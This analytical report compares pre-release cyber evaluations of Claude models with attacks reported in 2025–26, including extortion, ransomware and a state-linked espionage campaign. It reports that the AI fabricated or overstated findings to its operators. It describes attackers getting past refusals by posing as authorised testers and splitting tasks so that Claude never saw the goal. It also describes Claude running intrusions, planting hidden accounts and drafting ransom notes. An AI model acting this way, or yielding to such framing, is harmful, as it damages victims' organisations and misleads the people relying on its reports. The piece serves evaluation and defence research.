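The US and UK government institutes published a detailed joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests during a limited period before the model's release on 22 October 2024. The model was on sale when the British ransomware seller made his first known offer in January 2025, and during at least part of the Vietnam campaign.

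UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that it developed privately. Its reviewers rated each by the experience a person would need to solve it. The model had ten attempts at each (pass@10).

| Level of task | Person who could solve it | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Software engineer with little or no security knowledge | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
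| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| Practitioner or above | At least 3 years in security | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model was good at beginners' tasks and poor at harder ones. At apprentice level, it solved only one more task out of 14 than its predecessor. The pattern was similar for the skills closest to a real intrusion. In network operations, it solved 72% of the beginner tasks and none of the four harder ones. It also failed all eight tasks in planning and carrying out attacks that required apprentice skills or higher, though UK AISI considered eight tasks too few to support a strong conclusion.

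US AISI ran all 40 Cybench challenges, also with ten attempts at each. The model solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model, a difference smaller than the measurement error. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also ran a test closer to how a criminal would work, in which a person could give the model hints and approve or edit its actions. This help was not enough on three tasks that the model had failed alone. In one, the tester supplied the correct method and the skeleton of the code, and the model still could not write a working exploit. In another, the model found every device on the network and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out. This is the best public evidence from before 2025 that a person could not easily make up for the model's weaknesses, but it covers only three tasks, all involving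 exploits or network tricks, which require different abilities from ordinary programming.

The institutes wrote that their results should not be taken as a sign that the model was safe to release. They expected real users to find techniques that would improve its performance, and they pointed out that the tests had cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a larger budget might have achieved more. UK AISI had tried only one agent design and had not tested social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) or writing malicious code, which was the ransomware seller's business. US AISI listed malware, moving through a network and avoiding detection among the subjects for future tests, and added that watching how attackers misused released models would give better evidence of the real risk.

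### Opus 4 and the later British figures

The same two institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic agreed to give them a lightly redacted copy of its internal capabilities report. Anthropic published none of the institutes' results, so the public debate at the time took place without the most independent check on the model most relevant to the extortion and espionage cases.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in 2026, includes Opus 4 in a chart of average success rates on non-expert and apprentice challenges for models released since November 2022. Opus 4's result is an average of ten runs at each task, with a budget of up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run, but the text doesn't give the figure. A second chart, for practitioner and expert tasks, leaves out Opus 4 because it begins with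 models from August 2025. UK AISI also tested several models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The models it lists include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, but neither of the Claude 4 models released in May 2025.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the best models up to October 2025 without naming them. The best could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task, meaning one that typically requires more than ten years of experience.

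The 50% is not comparable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36% on apprentice tasks, because the 36% is pass@10 and the 50% is an average over single attempts. If the tasks were similarly difficult, the improvement that year was larger than the 14-point difference between the scores.

Release dates suggest that Opus 4 was not the first model to solve an expert task. UK AISI wrote in 2026 that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025. The institute dates models by release in its trends report. If it did the same here, the first model to complete one came out in April, when Anthropic released no model. Opus 4 may still have been able to solve some of these tasks by May.

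UK AISI's descriptions of its levels help in judging the 2025 attacks. Its apprentices include "less-skilled hackers for hire and opportunistic cyber criminals", and its practitioners include ransomware developers. By that scale, the best models of 2025 could do a low-level criminal's tasks about half the time without help. This does not show that they could replace the criminal, since each task is a separate puzzle and a real attack needs many steps to succeed in order. On one of the institute's cyber ranges, models increasingly found the first of nine flags but seldom the second or third, even though UK AISI tested each flag in isolation.

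UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, often much more easily for requests outside biology. This is relevant to Opus 4 because Anthropic had concentrated the model's new protections on biological risk, but the institute does not attribute its results to particular companies.

### Claude in hacking competitions

The institutes' challenges were static, with nobody attacking or defending while the model worked. Two of the seven competitions that Anthropic entered in 2025 had live opponents.

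| Competition | What it involved | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), western qualifier, 8 February | Defending a network against live attackers for 8 hours | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF, 7–17 March | Puzzles aimed at high-school students | 32 of 41 solved, 297th of 10,460 teams |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human, 14–16 March | Puzzles, open to people and AI agents | 19 of 20 solved, 30th of 161 teams |
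| CCDC, western regional, 28 March | Defending a network against live attackers for 16 hours | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF, 4 April | Very difficult puzzles | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier, 12–14 April | Very difficult puzzles | None solved |
| Airbnb, 24–26 June | Puzzles, by invitation to technology companies | 15 of 30 solved, 39th of about 180 teams |

Anthropic does not say which model versions it used. Six of the seven competitions took place before Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were released, so only the Airbnb result can reflect Claude 4 unless Anthropic used unreleased models. The first competition also came before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

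In the puzzle contests, Claude was fast at first and then made little further progress. At Airbnb it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days. Several copies of Claude worked on different puzzles at the same time, which a human team cannot easily match. At HackTheBox, the researcher in charge, who was moving house, started Claude 32 minutes late and left it to work alone. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had started on time, it would have finished 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams. The one puzzle it failed there was the hardest for people. At PlaidCTF Claude solved nothing, and neither did about 70% of the teams.

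During PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher typed the puzzles into the chat website and discussed them with it. It did much better with access to the tools in Kali Linux, which Anthropic also used in its own tests.

The two CCDC contests are the closest to real conditions, because the organisers' attackers could adapt to what Claude did. In February, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated terminal tool, and the attackers targeted it less aggressively than the human teams. Late in that contest it stopped working on the task and drifted into what Anthropic called quasi-philosophical rumination. In March it had better tools and specialised roles, such as one for responding to incidents, and it kept its services running through some attacks that hurt the human teams more. But it could never log in to one server, which showed an animated aquarium to everyone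 who connected. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and the summary it passed to a fresh copy of itself left out what it had been trying to do. Unlike the student teams, Claude also did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

Sixth out of nine is a modest result, but it is a poor measure of Claude's ability as an attacker because Claude was defending in both competitions. A defender has to work for hours without a serious lapse, whereas an attacker needs to get in only once.

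## What attackers did with Claude in 2025

Four of the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2025 involved breaking into organisations or selling the software to do it. In the campaign against Vietnam and the ransomware case, Claude mostly wrote code and gave advice. For the extortionist and the espionage group GTG-1002, it also ran commands inside the victims' networks. Nearly all the details come from Anthropic, which can see what people ask Claude to do but sees little of what then happens on a victim's machines.

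### Nine months against Vietnam

The Chinese actor who attacked Vietnamese organisations from about November 2024 or earlier was already a capable hacker. Anthropic found that the actor had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Anthropic linked the actor to China because the methods resembled those of Chinese state groups, the actor worked mainly in Chinese, and the targets matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia.

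By Anthropic's count, the actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of real intruders' methods. A tactic is a goal within an attack, such as getting in, stealing passwords or copying out data. The count measures only how widely the actor used Claude, because a tactic is included whether Claude wrote a whole tool for it or answered one question.

Claude wrote programs that scanned Vietnamese internet addresses, and tools for attacking websites built with WordPress, a common publishing system. It helped with cracking passwords and exploiting Linux flaws that give an intruder more control over a machine. It also analyzed scan results and helped plan how to move between machines. Anthropic described Claude's role as adviser, programmer and analyst, so the attacker presumably ran the attacks personally.

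The actor appears to have compromised major Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems, probably to collect intelligence. Anthropic discovered the campaign through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts search for suspicious activity without an automatic alert to prompt them. It then added monitoring and shared what it knew with the authorities.

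Automatic checks had worked in an earlier case. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's systems banned two of four accounts just opened by a North Korean group known for infecting programmers through fake job offers. The group abandoned the other two without entering a prompt. It had used internet addresses and domains that outside researchers had already linked to North Korea, which made it much easier to catch than an actor whose only suspicious behaviour was in their requests to Claude.

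### The ransomware seller

GTG-5004, the British ransomware seller, had far less skill. Anthropic thought he depended on Claude to write the encryption, to hide the software from security products, and to fix either part when it failed. His own contribution seems to have been telling Claude what he wanted next and selling the result.

He ran a ransomware-as-a-service business, in which one criminal makes the software and others buy it to attack victims. He charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a full kit with a web console, and $1,200 for a tool that hides Windows programs from antivirus software. He advertised on at least three dark-web forums, sometimes with demonstration videos, and claimed the products were for education and research only.

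Anthropic examined the software and considered it capable. The software encrypted files on a victim's computer and on shared network drives, and prevented the victim from restoring them. Anthropic did not report how many copies the seller sold or whether any buyer used one successfully, so the damage is unknown. It also did not explain how it found him. It banned his account and introduced new methods for detecting people who upload, modify or generate malware on its platform.

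The Russian-speaking malware developer in the same report understood the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write his code. He disguised his programs as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading tools and seems to have reached victims through fake downloads. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a possible sign that he was already using the malware on victims, though malware authors also upload their own work to see whether antivirus products recognise it. Anthropic found him with Clio, a tool that analyses how people use Claude while protecting their privacy.

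The two men started with very different knowledge, but both ended up with malware designed to avoid detection. Claude saved the Russian speaker time and supplied skills that the British seller apparently lacked.

### The extortion of at least 17 organisations

The extortionist GTG-2002 used Claude Code to attack government, healthcare, emergency services and religious organisations. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", a method in which the operator gives an AI agent a general goal, and the agent examines the network, writes and runs scripts, and tries again until it succeeds.

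Anthropic did not rate his skill. He wrote an instruction file, which Claude Code read as background to every request, with his preferred methods and a checklist for each new network. The file suggests that he knew how an intrusion proceeds, although he could have copied the material. He ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, the same system Anthropic used in its tests.

Before the break-ins, Claude found vulnerable VPN gateways and sorted them by country and type of technology. During the intrusions, it identified the most important servers, collected passwords and advised on how to gain further access. When antivirus software blocked one of the attacker's tools, Claude proposed other ways to disguise it. Claude then extracted data from victims including a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution. The data included social security numbers, bank details, patient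 records and documents covered by American arms-export controls.

The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files as a ransomware gang would. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to help him set a ransom, then wrote notes that quoted the victim's finances and number of employees and included threats based on the regulations in its industry. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and extorting the individuals named in it.

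Ransom demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually due within two or three days, though Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000. It did not say whether anyone paid, or how many of the 17 organisations were confirmed victims.

Anthropic's two accounts of this case differ in emphasis. In August, it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. In November, to show that the espionage campaign went further, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in this case and that the intrusions had begun with compromised VPNs. Both accounts can be true, since the attacker probably directed the work victim by victim and Claude chose the methods within those directions.

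Anthropic seems to have found him through the same ad hoc hunting that exposed the Vietnam campaign. It banned his accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began building a classifier to detect this kind of activity automatically.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

GTG-1002 was a well-resourced and professionally coordinated group, and Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, among them large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic did not name the victims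 or publish technical traces that outsiders could check.

GTG-1002 chose its 30 targets first, then looked for a way in, and succeeded with a handful. The extortionist had 17 victims in about a month, but he took whichever organisations he could get into, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The group's main technical contribution was a framework built around Claude Code, which connected Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving AI models access to tools. Claude could run commands on dedicated attack machines, operate a web browser, analyse code and check whether an attempted exploit had worked. The copies of Claude that shared the work were not shown its overall purpose. The framework also tracked progress, so an attack could continue over several days without anyone having to work out where it had stopped.

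Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the humans did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems, login methods and possible weaknesses at several targets at once | Gave the initial direction and little else |
| 3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested it and reported the results | Approved the move to active exploitation |
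| 4. Stealing credentials and moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, and worked out what each one gave access to | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the systems, credentials, stolen data and methods | Used the records to hand work over between operators |

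Like the extortionist, the operators began by telling Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Claude then surveyed several targets in parallel and kept separate notes on each. At one organisation the group breached, it mapped the whole internal network and picked out the databases and other valuable systems. At others, it listed hundreds of services.

In an example Anthropic gave from the third phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude scanned the target and found a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It researched the flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and wrote a report. After the person read the report and approved the attack, Claude used the code to get in and began exploring the internal systems.

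Claude had already developed and checked the exploit by the time a person decided whether to approve its use.

In the fifth-phase example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, found the accounts with the most privileges, and created a hidden account so that the group could return. It downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. The work took two to six hours in total, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. MITRE ATT&CK classes this gathering of data as staging, meaning that Claude collected it in one place before anything left the victim's network. If so, a person still controlled what went out, although Claude had created the hidden account before the review.

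Claude's records let one operator take over from another or resume after an interruption. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams once the first intrusions had achieved their aims. What those teams did with that access is not public.

#### How much of the work Claude did

People picked the target, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and decided which data to take and keep. In its online summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

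Anthropic also estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the attack, and people the rest. It based this on the pace, volume and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. At the busiest times, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could work. Anthropic's online summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the day after publication. Far more data also went into Claude than text came out, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for people to read.

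The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners, password crackers and software for attacking databases. It used little malware of its own and few advanced exploits, and its custom programming focused on connecting the existing tools to Claude. Anthropic inferred that less experienced groups with less money could now potentially run attacks on this scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated since, and that free attack frameworks now provide much of the software GTG-1002 had to build.

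#### Invented and overstated findings

According to Anthropic, Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its claimed results, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

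Anthropic did not say how long the operators spent checking results. The few minutes of review in its two examples leave little time for it, so either the operators checked at other times or most errors were easy to catch. A false password fails when someone tries it, but a false claim that a document is secret is harder to spot and could waste an intelligence analyst's time long after the intrusion.

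These errors did not prevent the confirmed intrusions. They may have contributed to the failures at other targets, but Anthropic did not say why those attempts failed.

#### Discovery

The group went undetected long enough to launch its campaign, but was then detected because the attack was sustained. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from the case. The company then improved its filters for hacking and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

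### The theft of Mexican government data

In February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's technical report, the attacker prepared in November 2025, started the main activity in late December and had compromised nine organisations by the time it ended in mid-February. Gambit found the evidence in material the attacker had left exposed, including long conversations with Claude, so this account does not depend on Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

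Claude objected at first and continued to refuse some requests, but it ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker typed 1,088 prompts, and Claude Code executed 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. He also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 servers at the tax authority. Gambit counted 195 million stolen taxpayer records, which is more than Mexico's population, so the count must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems.

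At the water utility in Monterrey, the attacker got into the office network, and Claude recognised on its own that one server was a gateway to the industrial equipment. It researched the product and tried many passwords, but none worked. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the techniques were well known and that Claude's contribution was speed. For example, Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept revising it as parts failed.

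None of these accounts identifies which Claude model the attacker used. Claims Journal mentions Opus 4.6, but only because Anthropic's spokesperson cited it as a newer model with better protection against misuse. The newest Sonnet and Opus models on sale in December 2025 were Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so their system cards are the most likely to apply. The Claude 4 card would apply only if the attacker used an older model.

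## Three ways to read the verdicts against the attacks

Anthropic judged that its models were not catastrophically dangerous at hacking, and in the same year attackers used them against dozens of organisations. The tests may have underestimated the models, they may have measured something other than what the attackers used, or the verdicts may have been broadly right. These explanations overlap, because a developer can score a model accurately and still draw too mild a conclusion. Nearly all the public argument concerns the espionage campaign, about which Anthropic made its boldest claims.

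### The tests underestimated the models

The clearest statement of this view appeared in *baybar's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, on the day of the November report. The pseudonymous user baybar compared Anthropic's account of the attack with the system card for Sonnet 4.5. In the card, Anthropic had reported the red teamers' impression that the model could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced operations. Six weeks later, it wrote that Claude had supported an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft "largely autonomously". baybar concluded that Anthropic's team had underestimated a dangerous ability, and that anyone relying on the card would have thought such an attack was not yet possible.

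Sonnet 4.5 was not on sale when Anthropic detected the campaign. baybar knew this and thought it made matters worse, because the attackers must have used an older model, presumably Opus 4.1 or possibly Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 had done better than the older models on hacking tests, so it could presumably run the same attack. If so, the red teamers were wrong about Sonnet 4.5 even though no attacker in the campaign had used it.

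That argument has two premises. The first is that a model with better test scores is at least as useful in a real attack, which is plausible here because the group could have connected Sonnet 4.5 to the same framework. The second, that the campaign was "mostly autonomous" in the sense the red teamers meant, is less certain. One person who replied to baybar pointed out that Anthropic had detected the attack about two weeks before it published the card. The commenter guessed that the company had taken the attack into account and did not consider it mostly autonomous, but agreed that the card understated the model's abilities.

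Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, which makes it mostly autonomous if autonomy is measured by labour, but people still made the important decisions. On the cyber ranges, where Anthropic saw a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's abilities, nobody approved or corrected the model's work. The red teamers could therefore have been right about a model working alone, and the card could still have given readers the wrong idea about a model working under light supervision.

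The argument is weaker when made with the Claude 4 card, which is the fairer comparison for the models the attackers could have had. In that card's results, Anthropic denied only that the models had "catastrophically risky capabilities" and did not say whether they could run mostly autonomous operations. The November account contradicts that denial only if the campaign was a catastrophe or showed that the model could cause one, and Anthropic claimed neither.

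The criticism applies better to Anthropic's explanation of its pwn challenges, which test attacks on insecure software. Anthropic wrote that models without these skills were unlikely to conduct autonomous operations or give experts meaningful help, and that the challenges were therefore effective for ruling out risk. Opus 4 solved just over half of them and Sonnet 4 solved a third. If one of these models did most of the work for a professional espionage group, a weak result ruled out much less than Anthropic thought.

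Opus 4 solved most of the easy pwn challenges, so it had some of the skill. In the same card, Anthropic wrote that models could give meaningful uplift in web attacks even with moderate success rates, and the exploit Anthropic described in November was a web attack. So the campaign casts doubt on one of the card's assumptions and supports another. If the group used Opus 4.1, the campaign contradicts even less, since Anthropic published so little about that model's hacking ability.

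Anthropic's reaction in November gives this reading some support. In the summary of its report, the company wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would evolve, but that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale". A developer whose tests had forecast the campaign well would presumably have been less struck by it. However, the remark is about how the models were used in practice, and may mean only that an attacker had exploited known abilities sooner than expected. Anthropic had also warned in the September card that improvement might come "potentially quite quickly", noting that only seven months separated Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Sonnet 4.5.

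The LessWrong comment ends with the broader claim that system cards increasingly understate what models can do, and that people will keep finding new abilities for months or even years after a release. One campaign is weak evidence for this. Attacks that fail because the model is not good enough rarely become public, so the known cases tend to be ones where the model did well.

*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which the testing company Irregular published after the November disclosure, reports that the best available models scored near zero on its hardest private tasks until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributed the jump to better reasoning, better training data and changes in the scaffolding. The contribution from scaffolding suggests that older models could have done better than they scored. The published figures don't show how large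 that contribution was, because Irregular averaged several models and the models changed over time.

### The tests measured something else

On this reading, the scores were accurate but measured the wrong ability. The hacking puzzles tested how hard a problem a model could solve by itself, while the attackers mostly needed many ordinary steps, such as scanning networks, trying passwords and sorting stolen files, done cheaply and on several targets at once. A model can fail a hard puzzle thirty times out of thirty and still do all of those steps well. Nobody quoted below makes the whole argument, which combines comments on the attack with what test designers have written about their own tests.

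One reply to baybar contains the central idea of this reading. The commenter accepted that Sonnet 4.5 probably could not do advanced operations, but thought this hardly mattered if simple ones were enough. The espionage group had relied on standard open-source tools that are not difficult to learn, and the commenter suspected that even older models with simple scaffolding could improve them. The commenter expected a better return from deceptive emails, such as one posing as the head of IT and asking staff for their shared passwords, although that sounds much less impressive than an AI that can hack. If the easy methods work this well, a model's failure to match top human hackers provides little safety.

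Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and New York University, made a similar point in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He called the attacks themselves "trivial and not scary", but he was worried that the AI had largely coordinated them. He compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, the first thing a beginner writes to show that the tools work.

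Anthropic came close to this view in November, when it wrote that hacking capabilities increasingly come from coordinating commonly available resources and less from technical innovation. In May it had expected states to benefit most from help with the advanced stages of an attack, but GTG-1002 mostly got help with routine ones.

People who build hacking tests have also described the limits of puzzles. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a set of multi-step scenarios, describes most task-based benchmarks as measuring discrete, narrow skills. UK AISI wrote in 2026 that even expert-level CTF challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network. Irregular had a new benchmark to promote, but both organisations have long run the older kind.

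UK AISI's distinction is usually a reason to think high scores might overstate the danger, though, because a model that solves puzzles may be unable to carry out a real attack. Explaining the 2025 attacks requires the opposite, that low scores on hard puzzles can understate the danger. For that to happen, someone or something other than the model has to connect the steps.

Irregular describes current models as good at the tactical level, where they write correct commands, read logs and suggest what to probe next, but weak at the strategic level. In realistic environments, it says, they struggle to keep to a plan over thousands of interactions, remember the network and what they have already tried, and recover from dead ends. GTG-1002's framework handled the planning and record-keeping, and people checked the findings, so Claude could do useful work without being good at any of these three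 things.

Irregular concluded that the campaign was consistent with models giving tactically useful help when they have suitable scaffolding and human assistance, though they are not robust enough for fully autonomous campaigns. Its judgment carries some weight because the company had tested Claude 4. But its knowledge of the attack appears to come from Anthropic, so its conclusion does not confirm Anthropic's account.

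The main objection to this reading is that Anthropic gave most weight to the network challenges and ranges, which involve several connected stages, rather than to isolated puzzles. The testers also saw some of the speed that attackers would value. In the Claude 4 evaluation, Irregular instructed the models to run several reconnaissance commands at once, because models tend to run only a few per message. Opus 4 did so and learned more about its targets in fewer turns, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically ran two or three simple commands. A score that records only whether the model found the flag doesn't capture this difference. This reading fits the published scores better than it fits everything the testers observed.

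Test designers have since moved towards measuring consequences. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the industry had begun redesigning its cyber measurements even before the US government started to rethink its own. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The benchmark was to focus on what a jailbreak leads to, not just whether one is possible. It concerns safeguards more than hacking ability, but it addresses a similar complaint about pass-or-fail tests.

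### The verdicts were broadly right

The case for the verdicts also has to be pieced together, partly from Anthropic's own documents and partly from people who doubted its account of the attack. Anthropic claimed only that Claude 4 lacked catastrophically risky abilities, not that it was useless to criminals. The extortion of at least 17 organisations and the break-ins by GTG-1002 were serious crimes, but a model can help with such crimes without being able to cause an economic catastrophe.

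Anthropic also warned repeatedly that the models were getting better. In May it said it expected improvements to continue. In July, introducing Irregular's evaluation, it wrote of a "crucial period" and said models were approaching human-level ability at attacks in some scenarios. The September card called improvement in more sophisticated areas the most striking result, and in October Anthropic wrote of an "inflection point" for AI in cybersecurity. These warnings are less impressive as forecasts than they look, because Anthropic had probably found the extortionist by July and knew of the espionage group by late September. Only the May statement certainly came before both discoveries.

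The testers had also identified some of the weaknesses that later troubled the attackers. Irregular had seen Claude 4 lose track of plans and misread its tools, and GTG-1002 needed software to keep track of the plan and people to check Claude's claims. The match is only partial, because Irregular's published evaluation does not mention invented data, though misreading a tool might lead a model to announce a success that didn't happen. Knowing about a weakness is also not very reassuring if attackers can work around it.

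Some evidence about novices also supports this. RAND, an American research organisation, had run a trial in which people attempted hacking challenges with help from AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants generally struggled and almost never solved the harder challenges, and that the improvement from AI help was not statistically significant. When the researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the AI solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had.

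This fits Anthropic's view that the 2025 models were not yet transforming what unskilled people could do. But a modest effect can fail to reach statistical significance, and the trial is weak evidence about experienced hackers such as GTG-1002. Part of the improvement between the two experiments may also come from a change in method rather than the newer model. In the earlier trial people did the hacking with help from an AI, and in the later one the agent did nearly all of it.

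#### Sceptics about the attack

If Anthropic exaggerated what Claude did, there was less for the tests to miss. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the AI seemed to have coordinated work under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure because complex stages of an attack are hard to chain together without people checking them, and she thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a senior lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, noted that state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years. He found details such as the split tasks and the invented findings believable, but thought the account overall was probably overstated.

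Security professionals were often harsher. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected several of their complaints. An offensive security specialist known as djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" because it contained none of the technical traces other defenders would need to look for the attack. Daniel Card, another security professional, said that many organisations still fail to set decent passwords or install updates, and that attackers already wreck them with simple scripts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. His accusation concerns motive and does not address what Claude did.

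Earlier reports had also described hackers using AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity presented technical evidence that a hacking group it tracks was using language models. The clues included nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of the group's campaigns. OpenAI published examples of misuse of its models the same month. Neither firm claimed automation on the scale Anthropic described, at least in the passages The Stack quotes. These cases show that hackers' use of AI was not entirely new, but they don't establish how far GTG-1002 had taken it.

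The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's then head of security, Jason Clinton, wrote that Claude Opus could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. Researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and its fix. A company can have reasons to play down its model's abilities when justifying a release and to play them up when presenting its research, so it is risky to treat either kind of statement as neutral.

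The sceptics don't quite support the tests. Those who think ordinary scripts could have done the same work are claiming that the attack required little from the model, and they don't need Anthropic's scores to say so. Card's complaint can even support the opposite worry, because automating simple attacks is dangerous if poorly defended organisations fall to them. Ajao and Mitrokotsa both said the incident was a cause for concern even if Anthropic had exaggerated it. Anthropic can't use the sceptics' doubts to defend its verdicts without retracting its November description of the campaign as a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI.

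### The questions that divide the readings

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

- How strong is the evidence about the attacks? The claim that the tests underestimated Claude depends heavily on Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did, which outsiders cannot check.
- How much of the attackers' work did the tests cover? If the ranges were a fair rehearsal of a real intrusion, it is harder to argue that the tests measured the wrong thing.
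- What counts as serious uplift? Anthropic's verdict looks sound if only a catastrophe counts, and much less so if a large increase in ordinary cybercrime also counts. The LessWrong commenters ran into a similar problem with the company's policy, whose description of dangerous cyber abilities includes "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". One found this very vague and read it as referring to something more sophisticated than GTG-1002's campaign.
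- Was the testers' elicitation good enough? If a better harness would have raised the scores considerably, the tests did underestimate the models, even if every result was accurate for the setup the testers used.

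## How much the attack reports prove about what the model could do

Nearly all the public evidence about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which acknowledged in its November report that it could see only the group's use of Claude. Anthropic would not necessarily know if an operator broke into a server by hand or discarded some of Claude's findings because they were wrong.

Anthropic was certain that the attackers used AI but had to infer much of the attack. Security firms usually have the opposite problem. Volexity could study a hacking group's attacks but had to infer from them that the group used AI. In a passage that The Stack quotes, it warned that no single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model.

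### What Anthropic left out

| Missing detail | What Anthropic disclosed | What outsiders can't work out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Only the names Claude and Claude Code | Which system card to compare with the attack |
| Prompts | The operators' cover story and their habit of splitting up tasks | How much expertise the operators put into their instructions |
| Technical indicators, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints | Nothing publicly | Whether the group also attacked their networks |
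| Victims | Types of organisation | Whether the victims' own records match the account |
| Number of successes | "A handful" of roughly 30 | The success rate |
| Names of the hacking tools | General types, such as network scanners and password crackers | How much of the work ordinary software did |

The prompts matter most for judging Claude's ability. If the operators wrote detailed instructions for every step, Claude needed much less skill than if they only named a target.

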